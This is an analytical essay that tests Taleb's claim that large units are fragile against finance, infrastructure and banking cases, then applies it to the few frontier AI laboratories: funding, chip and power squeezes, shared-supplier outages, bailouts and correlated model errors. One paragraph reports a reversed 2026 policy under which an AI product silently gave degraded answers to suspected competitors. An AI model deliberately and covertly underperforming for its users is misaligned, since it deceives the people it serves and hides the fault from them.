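# Taleb's claim that large units are fragile, applied to the concentration of AI in a few laboratories

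## Taleb's argument that size makes things fragile

A few companies, called frontier laboratories, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some people fear that having so few of them makes the industry fragile. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues more generally in *Antifragile* (2012) that a large unit loses disproportionately more from a shock than many small units of the same total size.

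Taleb had banks, airports and elephants in mind, and the argument has to stand up there before anyone carries it over to AI.

### The stone and the pebbles

Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of the book, retells a story from the Midrash Tehillim, a rabbinical commentary on the Psalms. A king swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone. He calms down and regrets the oath, but a king who breaks his oath is unfit to rule. An adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and pelting the son with them, and the son survives even though the total weight is the same.

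In one of Taleb's examples, a man survives being hit by many small stones, though a single stone of the same total weight would have killed him. He survives because harm grows faster than the weight of the stone, so a ten-pound stone does more than twice the damage of a five-pound one. Harm of this kind is convex, meaning that doubling the shock more than doubles the harm. (Taleb calls the same curve concave when he plots losses as negative numbers.) A thing is fragile if one large shock harms it more than many small shocks that add up to the same size. Taleb also compares a car that hits a wall once at 50 miles per hour with one that hits it ten times at 5 miles per hour. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so the fast crash releases a hundred times the energy of one slow crash and ten times the energy of all ten combined.

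Taleb argues that harm must be convex, meaning that it grows more than proportionally with the size of the shock, because small shocks are so common. The earth has close to eight thousand tremors below magnitude 2 every day, and only the rare large earthquake makes the news. Similarly, suppose a person would die from a fall of ten metres. If harm were proportional to height, a drop of one millimetre would do a ten-thousandth of that damage, and someone pacing about the living room would be dead within hours. Anything that survives a lifetime of small shocks must therefore suffer much less harm per unit of shock from them than from a large one. The rule holds only up to a point, since a cup that has already shattered cannot get much worse.

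This is a good argument that the curve is convex somewhere, but it doesn't show how steep the curve is. It also leaves out repair. Bodies heal between small knocks, which helps explain, along with convexity, why the harm doesn't accumulate.

*Working With Convex Responses* (2022) defines fragility as the way a system suffers when its surroundings vary beyond some preset threshold. The two definitions are closely related, as Taleb's example of road traffic shows. If 90,000 cars use a road in one hour and 110,000 in the next, traffic moves much more slowly than if 100,000 use it in each. The quiet hour shortens trips a little and the crowded hour lengthens them a lot, so the variation slows traffic even though the average number of cars is the same.

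In the story, the adviser breaks up the stone and leaves the son whole, but Taleb recommends breaking up the banks and companies, which correspond to the son. To get from the story to that recommendation, he still needs a reason why large units should meet larger shocks or be harmed more by the same ones.

### Why a squeeze costs more for the large

Taleb attributes the fragility of large units to squeezes, situations in which someone must buy or sell at once, whatever the price. He imagines a traveller from New York who has to be in Germany for a partner's doctoral defence and has a $400 ticket to Frankfurt via London. The airline cancels the London flights, and the traveller has to pay $4,000 for a last-minute seat to Frankfurt.

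Size plays no part in that story, since the passenger needs only one seat, but it matters in the example of the elephant. Suppose a household can afford to keep an elephant in ordinary times, and then water runs short. The owner cannot put off buying water, and each extra gallon costs more than the last. To use invented figures, say water normally costs $1 a gallon, and in the shortage the first gallon still costs $1 but each one after it costs ten cents more than the one before. A dog that needs two gallons then costs its owner $2.10 instead of $2.00, an overrun of 5%. An elephant that needs fifty gallons costs $172.50 instead of $50, an overrun of 245%. The overrun grows as a share of the normal bill because a large buyer's own purchases push up the price it pays. In this sense squeezes "become nonlinearly costlier as size increases," in the words of the published book, extracted in Value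 Investing World's *Nassim Taleb quotes* (2013).

The example depends on two conditions that Taleb does not dwell on. The first is that the elephant needs a lot of water relative to the supply. Its owner would have no problem beside a big enough lake. The second is that the dogs do not all go thirsty at once. If the same drought left all twenty-five thirsty, they would need the same fifty gallons as the elephant, and the water would cost the same in total.

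### Société Générale, January 2008

Taleb's main example is the loss that the French bank Société Générale suffered in January 2008. Over a weekend, the bank discovered that an employee, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly been making enormous bets on the stock market. On Monday the 21st, according to Taleb, it rushed to sell close to $70 billion of stock that it had not known it owned. American markets were shut for a holiday and trading was thin. Prices fell by nearly a tenth, and the sale cost the bank close to $6 billion.

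Taleb argues that a sale a tenth of the size would have cost nothing, because the market would have absorbed $7 billion without panic and perhaps without anyone noticing. He concludes that ten smaller banks, each with a rogue trader like Kerviel but proportionally smaller positions, would have lost almost nothing in total, provided the traders acted independently and at random times.

According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), Kerviel held futures on share indices (contracts whose value follows the index) rather than shares. He built the €49 billion position between 2 and 18 January, and the bank took three days to sell it. The loss on the position was €6.4 billion. The bank subtracted a hidden profit of €1.5 billion that Kerviel had made in 2007 and reported a loss of €4.9 billion, or $7.1 billion in the conversion by Reuters' *SocGen reels from record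 7 billion U.S. dollar rogue trader fraud*. Taleb's figure of $70 billion for the position is therefore about right. His $6 billion is lower than either loss figure, but he means it as the cost of the sale alone.

Claire Dumas, a witness for the bank at Kerviel's trial, said that the position had already lost €2.7 billion when the bank found it, before any selling began, according to Next Finance's courtroom report, *Proces Kerviel Donnez votre avis*. That leaves €3.7 billion, about $5.4 billion at the time, for the three days of selling. The sale itself caused at most that much of the loss, since prices might have fallen over those days anyway.

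Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) put the bank's selling at no more than about 8% of each day's trading in the futures concerned. It attributed the fall in European markets to one that had begun in Asia overnight, where Hong Kong's main index dropped 5.4% before Europe opened. The French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, agreed in her *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008). She granted that any sale lowers the price, other things being equal, but denied that the bank's selling had caused the slide.

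Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) came to nearly the opposite view in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. In their model, selling a given share of a day's trading moves prices much further in a busy market than in a quiet one, so selling 8% of the volume in index futures has a large effect. The model predicts that selling Kerviel's position would push European prices down by 10.8%. They fell by 9.4% between Friday's close and Monday's low. On this account, the sale cost the bank between €2.7 and €3.3 billion, or roughly $4 to $5 billion.

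The model's prediction is close to the actual fall, perhaps too close, since it attributes more than the whole fall to the sale and none to the bad news from Asia. It also predicts a drop of 0.6% for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices fell by 5.1%. The rival models that Kyle and Obizhaeva tested predict that the 2008 sale lowered prices by only 0.1% to 1.2%. If one of those is right, the sale cost less than €0.6 billion and the falling market caused the rest of the loss. Economists have not settled how much the sale cost, but even the estimate most favourable to Taleb is below his $6 billion.

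Taleb's point about a sale of a tenth of the size holds up better. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's model, the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, and the seller loses on average half of that fall on everything sold. For €50 billion and a fall of 10.8%, the cost is about €2.7 billion. For €5 billion, the fall is about 1.08% and the cost about €27 million, a hundredth as much. Ten such sales, far enough apart for prices to recover in between, would cost €270 million, a tenth of the cost of the single large sale. This saving depends on Taleb's condition that the sales happen at random times. Ten banks that sold in the same three days would save nothing, because the market would face the same €50 billion.

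Splitting the position would have done less to reduce the losses Kerviel had made before the sale, because a loss on a falling index is proportional to the holding. Ten traders with a tenth of the same bet each, over the same fortnight, would have lost as much between them as he did. Gains would have offset some of the losses only if the traders had bet differently or at different times. Kerviel himself had made a profitable bet in 2007, when he built up a position of €28 billion on a falling market. He closed it that November, and it produced Société Générale's hidden profit of €1.5 billion. That position was more than half the size of the later one, but nobody was forcing him to close it in three days, whereas the size of the January 2008 position was damaging because it was sold in a hurry.

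Taleb holds that the inquiries that blamed weak controls and poor vigilance were plainly mistaken, and that the problem was primarily size. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, reached a different conclusion when it reprimanded Société Générale in July 2008 and fined it €4 million. According to its decision, in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), managers did not follow the trader's daily activity, ask where his unlikely profits came from, or make him take the holidays that the bank's rules required. His desk had no limit on gross positions, and its traders could create and delete transactions in the computer system themselves. The regulator concluded that these failings had made the fraud and its grave financial consequences possible.

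The two sides are partly answering different questions. Weak controls explain how one trader could hold €49 billion without the bank's knowledge, and size explains why selling the position was so expensive. But the dates are evidence against Taleb's "primarily". The futures exchange Eurex queried Kerviel's trading in November 2007, and his supervisor and the compliance department accepted his explanations without checking them. He built the €49 billion position the following January, so a proper check in November might well have prevented it.

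Taleb could reply that controls eventually fail everywhere, and that larger firms lose more when they do. The same issue of the bulletin contains a case that supports this argument. Five days after its decision on Société Générale, the Commission bancaire fined a small investment firm, Europe Finance et Industrie, €100,000. Controls there were far worse, with no checks at all on the trading room. Yet inspectors found a capital shortfall of €4.7 million, about a thousandth of what Société Générale lost. This is only one firm, and an opponent could just as well cite it to show that small firms neglect their controls.

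### Visible gains, hidden risks

The usual explanation for why companies keep growing is economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of each unit falls as output grows. Taleb does not deny that such savings exist, but he argues that people overlook the risks that come with them. "The gains from size are visible but the risks are hidden," he writes in the extracts from the book at Value Investing World. A merged company can report its savings every year, while the squeeze that would cancel them may not come for decades. Taleb's example is French nuclear power, which looked cheap until the Fukushima disaster of 2011 sent the French scrambling to add safety features at any cost. The original comparison with other fuels had not included that expense.

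Taleb's argument depends on the risk being hidden. If managers and investors already allowed for it, a large company might be fragile and still be worth having. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander raises this difficulty about much of the book. He says the advice makes sense only if people systematically misjudge fragility, and he is not sure that Taleb ever shows they do. Taleb does offer evidence about size, chiefly the poor record of corporate mergers and the cost overruns of large construction projects.

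Taleb also limits his claim. According to a newspaper adaptation of the book, which appears in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, great size produces fragility "when it exceeds a certain threshold", and can then wipe out all the gains from economies of scale. Below that threshold, growth may simply be beneficial. Taleb gives no figure for the threshold, and probably no single figure would fit banks, animals and power stations. His examples suggest that the threshold depends on whatever has to absorb the shock. He complains, for instance, of theatres that keep getting larger while the exit door stays the same size. A thousand people can leave safely in half an hour, but not in one minute after someone shouts "fire".

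## When splitting a large unit reduces losses

Whether splitting a large unit reduces losses depends mainly on how fast harm grows with the size of the shock. Suppose a shock of size x does harm equal to k times x to the power b, where k sets the scale and b sets how sharply the curve bends. If b is 1, doubling the shock doubles the harm, and if b is 2, it quadruples the harm.

Now divide the shock equally among N separate units. Each of them meets a shock of x/N and suffers harm of k(x/N)^b, so together they suffer

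N × k(x/N)^b = N^(1−b) × kx^b

The harm to the single large unit would have been kx^b. Splitting therefore multiplies the total harm by N^(1−b), which reduces it if b is above 1, leaves it unchanged if b is exactly 1, and increases it if b is below 1. With ten units, the total falls to a tenth when b is 2 and more than triples when b is 0.5.

Splitting a shock can increase the total harm when the shock is far larger than needed to destroy its target. A stone ten times heavier than one that would kill a man still kills only one man, but if it is cut into ten pieces and each falls on a different man, ten die. Taleb accepts this limit in Longplayer's *To Stewart Brand*, where he applies his rule only "up to the point of breaking". His chapter *Small is Beautiful* applies the same reasoning to pollution, using an S-shaped curve on which harm first accelerates with the dose and then levels off.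 Splitting a dose reduces the total harm if the pieces land on the lower part of that curve, but increases it if each piece is still big enough to do nearly all the damage that any dose can do.

### The Société Générale sale in numbers

Economists have some idea of what b is for a forced sale of shares. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's model, a sale a tenth of the size costs a hundredth as much, so b is 2. Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2005), in *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility*, present evidence for a lower b in the trading of individual stocks. They find that the price moves roughly with the square root of the amount traded, so selling four times as much moves it twice as far. The cost is the amount sold multiplied by the price move, which makes b about 1.5, though Gabaix and colleagues treat the exact figure as an open question.

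The table starts from Taleb's figure of $6 billion for the Société Générale sale and splits the sale among ten banks that sell at different times.

| Value of b | Cost of each small sale | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 billion | $6 billion |
| 1.5 | $0.19 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2 | $0.06 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 3 | $0.006 billion | $0.06 billion |

The $6 billion is probably too high, but the proportion saved doesn't depend on the starting figure. With b at 1.5, splitting saves more than two-thirds of the cost. That is well short of Taleb's conclusion that the ten banks would have lost close to nothing, which would hold only if b were about 3 or if the market absorbed any sale below some size without moving.

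The pieces also have to be of similar size. If one bank had held nine-tenths of the position and another had held a tenth, their separate sales would still have cost a total of $5.3 billion when b is 1.5, compared with $4.2 billion for two equal halves.

### Testing for convex harm without knowing b

Good estimates of b are rare outside financial markets. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) defines fragility without one. It sets a threshold well below normal outcomes and adds up all the losses beyond it, each weighted by its probability. A thing's fragility is the rate at which this sum rises when the average deviation on the bad side rises slightly. The paper proves that a thing is fragile to an outside source of shocks when its harm from those shocks is convex in the region of large losses.

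Their practical test needs only three points on the curve. In their example, a government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, which is above 200 billion, so the harm accelerates as unemployment rises, and the government's deficit forecast is too optimistic even if it is right about average unemployment.

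Taleb and Douady also point out that the answer depends on the loss threshold. One thing can be more fragile than another to moderate losses and less fragile to extreme ones. A corner shop might go under in a recession that barely affects a supermarket chain, yet the chain could be more fragile in a disaster. The claim that large units are fragile is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the size of loss.

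### When the pieces fail together

The savings in the table disappear if all ten banks sell in the same market on the same day, since the total cost then returns to $6 billion. With b at 1.5, each bank loses about three times what it would have lost by selling alone. Partial overlap gives a total in between, such as $2.7 billion if the banks sell in five pairs.

So the argument assumes that units fail independently, meaning that one unit's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The opposite is common failure, in which one cause makes many units fail at once. Common failure doesn't always cancel the benefit of splitting. Ten cups that fall off ten tables at the same moment break no worse than they would on different days, because the damage to one cup doesn't add to the damage to another. Timing matters when harm accumulates in something the units share, such as a market price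 or a water supply, or when the surviving units could have taken over the work of those that failed.

Taleb's later work makes independence a condition for reducing losses by splitting. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) recommends spreading exposure equally over many sources of risk, but adds that this works best when the sources are uncorrelated, and that total exposure must also be reduced when they are correlated. Its example is the crash of 2008. Financial firms had grown steadily more dependent on one another, and decades of calm hid how easily a failure in one place could spread to the rest.

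Debt is one way failures spread. When a firm that has borrowed heavily cannot repay, its lenders become cautious and other borrowers can't renew their loans. In the essay at Farnam Street, Taleb contrasts this with the technology companies that collapsed in 2000. They had raised their money by selling shares, and their failures did not spread to the wider economy.

It is hard to know in advance whether units are independent. In *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to *Antifragile*, Taleb recalls from his years as a trader that a correlation of 0.8 over one long period could become −0.2 over another, and that correlations changed even more abruptly under stress. He uses this to criticize standard portfolio theory, but it also counts against relying on small units. Ten small banks may look independent for years and then all need to sell in the same week.

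The same appendix discusses the Irish potato famine, which killed a million people and drove a million more to emigrate. Irish agriculture was spread across many small farms, but they depended on the same crop, so one disease could ruin them all.

### Shocks of random size

The splitting rule so far assumes a shock of known size, but real shocks vary, and the largest may cause most of the damage. Shami (2019), in *The Evolution of Decentralized ICT Networks*, follows Taleb in treating shock size as random, and assumes a Pareto distribution, in which large shocks are rare but more common than under a bell curve. Each doubling of the size divides the chance of a shock at least that large by 2^α, so a low α means that extreme shocks are relatively common.

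If the smallest possible shock is L, the average harm to a single large unit is kαL^b/(α − b). Splitting the unit into N pieces multiplies the harm from every shock, and therefore the average, by N^(1−b). The average is finite only if α is greater than b. Otherwise, extreme shocks are common and harmful enough to make it infinite, however many pieces there are.

Shami arrives at a different exponent, α(1/b − 1). With α at 3 and b at 1.5, his formula implies that splitting a unit into ten cuts average harm to a tenth, while the direct calculation shows a fall to only about a third. The formulas differ because his integral starts from kL^b/N, but the least harm a fragment can suffer is k(L/N)^b. Correcting this error gives an exponent of 1 − b. The error exaggerates the benefit of splitting but does not change the conditions under which splitting helps.

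### Losses outside the firm

A firm's owners can lose no more than the capital they have put in. Any loss beyond that is an external loss, which falls on creditors, customers or taxpayers. If a firm with $10 billion of capital loses $30 billion, the owners lose $10 billion and the external loss is $20 billion.

Taleb and Tapiero (2010), in *Risk externalities and too big to fail*, argue against very large institutions, using rogue trading as their main example. They assume that a firm's own losses stop at its capital but external losses have no limit. Their test is whether expected external losses accelerate as the firm puts more capital at risk (a positive second derivative). Suppose that going from $10 billion to $20 billion of capital at risk adds $1 billion to expected external losses, and going from $20 billion to $30 billion adds $3 billion more. The losses are accelerating, so by this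 test the firm should not be allowed to become too big to fail.

If external losses follow the power rule, with capital at risk in place of x, their second derivative is positive exactly when b is above 1. This is the same test as before, applied to other people's losses. The owners' losses level off at the point where everyone else's begin, so owners can still find growth attractive long after it has become dangerous for the public.

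Taleb and Tapiero deliberately consider only harm to outsiders in their test. A positive result therefore shows that a smaller firm would impose less risk per dollar of capital, but not that the reduction is worth whatever the public would lose by having smaller firms.

### Dams, roads and railways

*Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct attempt to test Taleb's idea on real projects. It compares the planned and actual costs of 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. The average cost overrun was 96%, far above the median of 27%, because a minority of dams had very large overruns. One dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate.

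Planners typically expected a dam's benefits to be 1.4 times its costs, so a 40% cost overrun was enough to eliminate the net benefit. Ansar and colleagues call a project that passes this point broken.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share past the 40% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dams | 245 | 96% | 47% |
| Rail | 79 | 44% | just over 50% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 39 | 37% | 25% |
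| Roads | 239 | 22% | 14% |

These figures show that large dams are bad investments more often than roads are, but they don't show that size is the reason, because dams also differ from roads in geology, engineering and the countries that build them. If overruns followed the power rule, they would grow as a share of the budget in proportion to size^(b−1). A researcher could then estimate b by comparing small dams with large ones, but this sample has no small dams.

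Cost overruns also varied by location, averaging 11% for the 40 dams in North America and 104% for the rest. Ansar and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is close to Taleb's, since a dam of a given size is a much bigger undertaking for a poor country than for a rich one. The second is bad forecasting. North American firms advised on three-quarters of the dams and may have relied too heavily on their experience at home. When the World Bank assessed the Guavio dam in Colombia, for instance, it tested the effect of a 15% rise in costs. Costs rose to six times the estimate, and the utility that owned the dam went bankrupt. Size may well have made that failure worse, but a 15% margin would also have been inadequate for a much smaller dam with the same problems.

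Drawing on Flyvbjerg's earlier work, Taleb argues that the size of each indivisible segment matters more than the size of the whole project. A road is built in short stretches, and builders can correct a small mistake on one stretch when they build the next, so long roads do no worse than short ones. A bridge or tunnel has to work as a whole, and its overruns increase markedly with size. A dam is an extreme case because it holds back no water when it is 90% complete.

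The averages for roads, bridges and dams fit this account, but rail fits it less well. Workers lay track in stretches, much as they build roads, yet more than half of the rail projects passed the 40% mark. Perhaps a railway is less divisible than it looks, because trains can't run until the signals, stations and tunnels are all ready. Extreme overruns were still smaller for rail than for dams. One rail project in ten overran by more than 90%, while one dam project in ten overran by more than 207%.

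### Mergers

Mergers are weaker evidence that size is harmful. Taleb observes that merged companies at best gain nothing from their greater size, and concludes that something about size harms corporations. But he cites the economist Richard Roll's "hubris hypothesis", that mergers do poorly because managers are overconfident.

Hubris, rather than fragility, may explain why mergers disappoint. An overconfident manager who pays $12 billion for a company worth $10 billion has made a bad deal even if the combined firm is sound, and the sellers are $2 billion better off. Disappointing results in ordinary years are also weak evidence about squeezes, which are rare. Taleb needs a comparison, in bad years, between merged firms and similar firms that stayed separate. If the merged firms lost more in a crisis than the separate firms did in total, that would support his claim, whatever the buyers had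 paid.

### Many small banks and a few large ones

Banking in the 1930s is a counterexample to Taleb's claim. The United States had many thousands of banks, most of them small and local, and thousands failed in the early years of the Depression. Canada had about ten large banks with branches across the country, and none of them failed.

Taleb's argument assumes that a large unit faces a proportionally large shock, as Société Générale did in 2008. A bank with branches in many regions instead faces many small shocks that partly offset one another. For example, ten regions might each have a 10% chance every year of a local slump that costs the banks there $9 million. If each region has its own bank with $5 million of capital, an average of one bank fails each year. A single bank that covers all ten regions, with $50 million of capital, fails only if at least six of them have a slump in the same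 year. If the slumps are independent, that happens about once in 7,000 years.

Independence therefore helps the large bank here, whereas in Taleb's example it helped the small ones. If the slumps always come together, the large bank loses this advantage and fails in one year out of ten, as the small ones do. The Depression struck all of Canada, so having branches in many regions can only be part of the reason its banks survived.

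## What could be fragile about a few large AI laboratories

Taleb has commented on AI several times since the start of 2025, mostly as an investor. He does not appear to have applied his argument about size to AI laboratories, but others have made a similar case, usually without citing him.

### Taleb on concentration and on AI

Concentration means that a few organisations hold most of a capability or supply most of its users. Taleb (2025), in *The World in Which We Live*, a lecture to the Ron Paul Institute, attributes it to connectivity. Opera singers could once make a living in their own towns, but recordings now let a few stars take most of the income. Taleb says concentration isn't inherently bad and becomes a problem only when it is "sticky at the top". Google replaced the search engine AltaVista very quickly, but replacing Google today would be much harder.

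The lecture ends by praising small city-states such as Venice and Singapore, but only in terms of government. The lecture's only remark about AI is that AI makes social media harder to manipulate.

Taleb's other comments concern the stock market. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals, and the chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day. Taleb said that falls two or three times larger should be expected, and that the economy was fragile because so much wealth had come from so few stocks (Ma, 2025, *‘The Black Swan’ author warns future selloffs could be 2-3 times worse*). In February 2026 he said that investors overestimated how long the leading AI companies would stay ahead (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*). That October he compared AI with earlier technology booms, in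 which the pioneers rarely made money (InternetUA, 2026, *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ*).

These warnings are for shareholders, and they don't show that one large laboratory would lose more from a shock than several small ones. They are also hard to reconcile with a worry about concentration. If newcomers will soon displace today's leaders, the industry's concentration is fairly harmless by the standard of Taleb's own lecture.

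### The case made by others

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes the case against concentration without drawing on Taleb. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects to the usual conclusion that a few companies should therefore control access to it. In his view, safety comes from correcting errors, and medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory.

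This argument is about who can find mistakes. It doesn't depend on harm being convex or, strictly, on the number of laboratories. Three companies that let outsiders inspect their models might correct errors faster than thirty that kept everything secret.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to Taleb's reasoning, again without citing him in its discussion of concentration. It attributes civilization's resilience to its many institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons. If these institutions all hand their decisions to a few similar models, they will make the same mistakes instead of scattered human ones. The paper compares this to dependence on a single crop, as in the Irish famine.

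Two papers cite Taleb. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites *Antifragile* for the claim that too much centralization creates brittle single points of failure, but its subject is how to divide authority over AI among governments, companies and the public. *Position* (2025), whose full title calls for an "antifragile perspective" on AI safety, uses a different idea of his, that some things improve when exposed to shocks.

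The entrepreneurs David and Daniil Liberman have a business interest in the question. Liberman and Liberman (2026), in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI*, warn that businesses depend on a handful of AI providers whose terms can change overnight. Their remedy is a decentralized computing network, and they are the creators of one, called Gonka. They give these figures for concentration:

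| Part of the industry | Who holds it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for data centres (GPUs) | Nvidia | 85% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 63% |
| High-performance AI computing | United States | about 75% |
| High-performance AI computing | China | about 15% |

The Libermans add that two companies take most of the revenue of firms built around AI, a claim they attribute to the news site The Information. They have a reason to choose striking numbers, and the cloud figure covers all kinds of computing, not only AI. Even so, the table suggests that laboratories depend on the same suppliers, which a count of laboratories would miss. If a laboratory were split in two, both halves would still buy chips from Nvidia and probably rent computers from the same three companies.

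The cost of entry is also rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) said that developing a leading model often cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By mid-2026 Konwinski put the full cost in the billions.

### Squeezes on the laboratory

Taleb's argument applies to a laboratory only if the laboratory sometimes needs something immediately and its size makes that thing disproportionately expensive. Chips, electricity and money are the obvious candidates.

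OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran short of chips in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs" and would have to release its new model, GPT-4.5, to its highest-paying subscribers first. This was a mild squeeze, since other subscribers waited only about a week.

Electricity is a better match for the elephant, because a large data centre can need more power than the local grid has to spare. When Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre in Memphis, it brought in gas turbines rather than wait for a large enough grid connection. A laboratory that needed only a few racks of computers could have rented them in an existing building. Ten small laboratories in ten cities might therefore have avoided the problem, but ten in Memphis would together have needed the same turbines.

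The financial pressure is much greater. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By those figures, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. In November 2025, Altman had put OpenAI's commitments to data centres and chips at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That is more than four times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread unevenly and OpenAI may be able to renegotiate some of them, but it depends on investors and lenders to keep operating.

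Some of that money is less certain than it seemed. Nvidia had announced an agreement to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2026 that the investment was "never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026).

A large AI laboratory could be fragile in Taleb's sense if it ran short of money. Many investors can put $1 billion into a company, but few can put in $50 billion, so a large laboratory that had to raise money in a bad month might have to accept whatever terms those few offered. Société Générale had a similar problem in 2008, when it was selling futures rather than its own shares. For OpenAI this is only a possibility so far, since it has kept raising the money it needs. Its $10.9 billion loss does not in itself make it fragile, because ten laboratories a tenth of its size, with the same ratio of costs to revenue, would together lose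 as much.

Long contracts protect a large laboratory from shortages but expose it to a fall in demand. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory chips, with a target of 900,000 silicon wafers a month, or roughly 40% of world output according to press reports. A buyer this large can reserve its supply before a shortage begins, leaving smaller buyers to compete for the rest. If demand for AI falls, however, a laboratory with firm contracts must still pay for chips and buildings it no longer needs, while a small one that rents by the month can stop renting.

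A squeeze can hurt a small company badly. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory much smaller than OpenAI, has relied on chips in overseas data centres, and the United States has been restricting Chinese companies' access to them. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. That could delay each new model by six months, compared with the one-week delay that OpenAI's shortage caused in a release to some customers.

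This is good evidence that being small doesn't protect a laboratory, but weak evidence that being small makes it more vulnerable. Moonshot is vulnerable because it is Chinese, and a larger Chinese laboratory that relied on the same data centres would face the same restrictions. We also can't infer much from the comparison about ten small laboratories in ten countries, since one government's rule would not affect them all in the same way.

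A government may also rescue a laboratory that it considers too important to lose. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company hoped for a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make it easier to borrow for data centres. She soon retracted the remark, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout. He said the United States had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place.

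Some writers doubt that governments would hold to this. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI's ambitions with the position of the British East India Company in the 1770s. Britain rescued the company with subsidies and protective laws because its collapse would have damaged the empire. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a public takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A bailout would make the laboratory less fragile, but taxpayers would bear part of the loss, which would be an external loss in Taleb and Tapiero's terms.

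### What a failure does to users

Sacks's reply assumes that users can move to another laboratory, which depends on how much room the others have. Suppose that every laboratory keeps spare computing capacity equal to a quarter of its normal load, and that users can switch instantly. If a laboratory with 20% of users fails, the others have just enough room for them. If one with 30% fails, the others have room for only 17.5%, and 12.5% of all users are left without service. If one with 60% fails, half of all users are left without service. Doubling the size of the failed laboratory from 30% to 60% therefore quadruples the number of people left without service. The harm is convex because everyone must share a limited supply, as in Taleb's example of the elephant.

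Real users can't switch instantly. A company that has built its software around one model has to test and adjust that software for another, and a hospital or bank may also need new approvals. Laboratories short of chips may have less than a quarter to spare.

With more laboratories, fewer people would lose service at the same time, so one hospital or newspaper could cover for another. A typical user would still have as many outages. If every laboratory is down 1% of the time, a person who relies on one of them has no service 1% of the time, whether there are two laboratories or twenty.

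That benefit requires the laboratories to fail at different times, but on 18 November 2025 ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for users during an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file it sends to all its machines, and the software that read the file could not handle the larger size. According to the company's account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the failures began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. Someone who paid for both services as a precaution could have lost access to both, although nothing was wrong with either model.

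Financial regulators worry about this kind of hidden dependence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British finance, explains that a bank can see which AI supplier it uses but not how many other banks use the same one. Even if each bank chooses sensibly, their choices together expose them to a common failure that no single bank can prevent. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among AI suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system, and Britain already has special rules for suppliers that many financial firms depend on.

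A laboratory can also harm its users through a deliberate change. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. Researchers objected and the company reversed the policy, as Konwinski recounts. Silent changes are worse than outages in one way, because users who don't know anything is wrong have no reason to switch. But the episode also shows an advantage of concentration, since a company that serves millions of people can correct a mistake for all of them at once, while a flaw in a hundred separate models has to be corrected in each one.

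### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A user might guard against flaws in one company's model by checking its answers against another's. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions had four options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time.

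When two models are both wrong, someone comparing them would therefore see them disagree, and so notice a problem, in 40% of cases instead of 67%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to be more alike. But the larger and more accurate models, which people would most want to use to check each other, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

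The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one model fails where another succeeds. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two people who had never met might pick the same one more than a third of the time. Still, the result makes it hard to treat five laboratories as independent sources of judgement.

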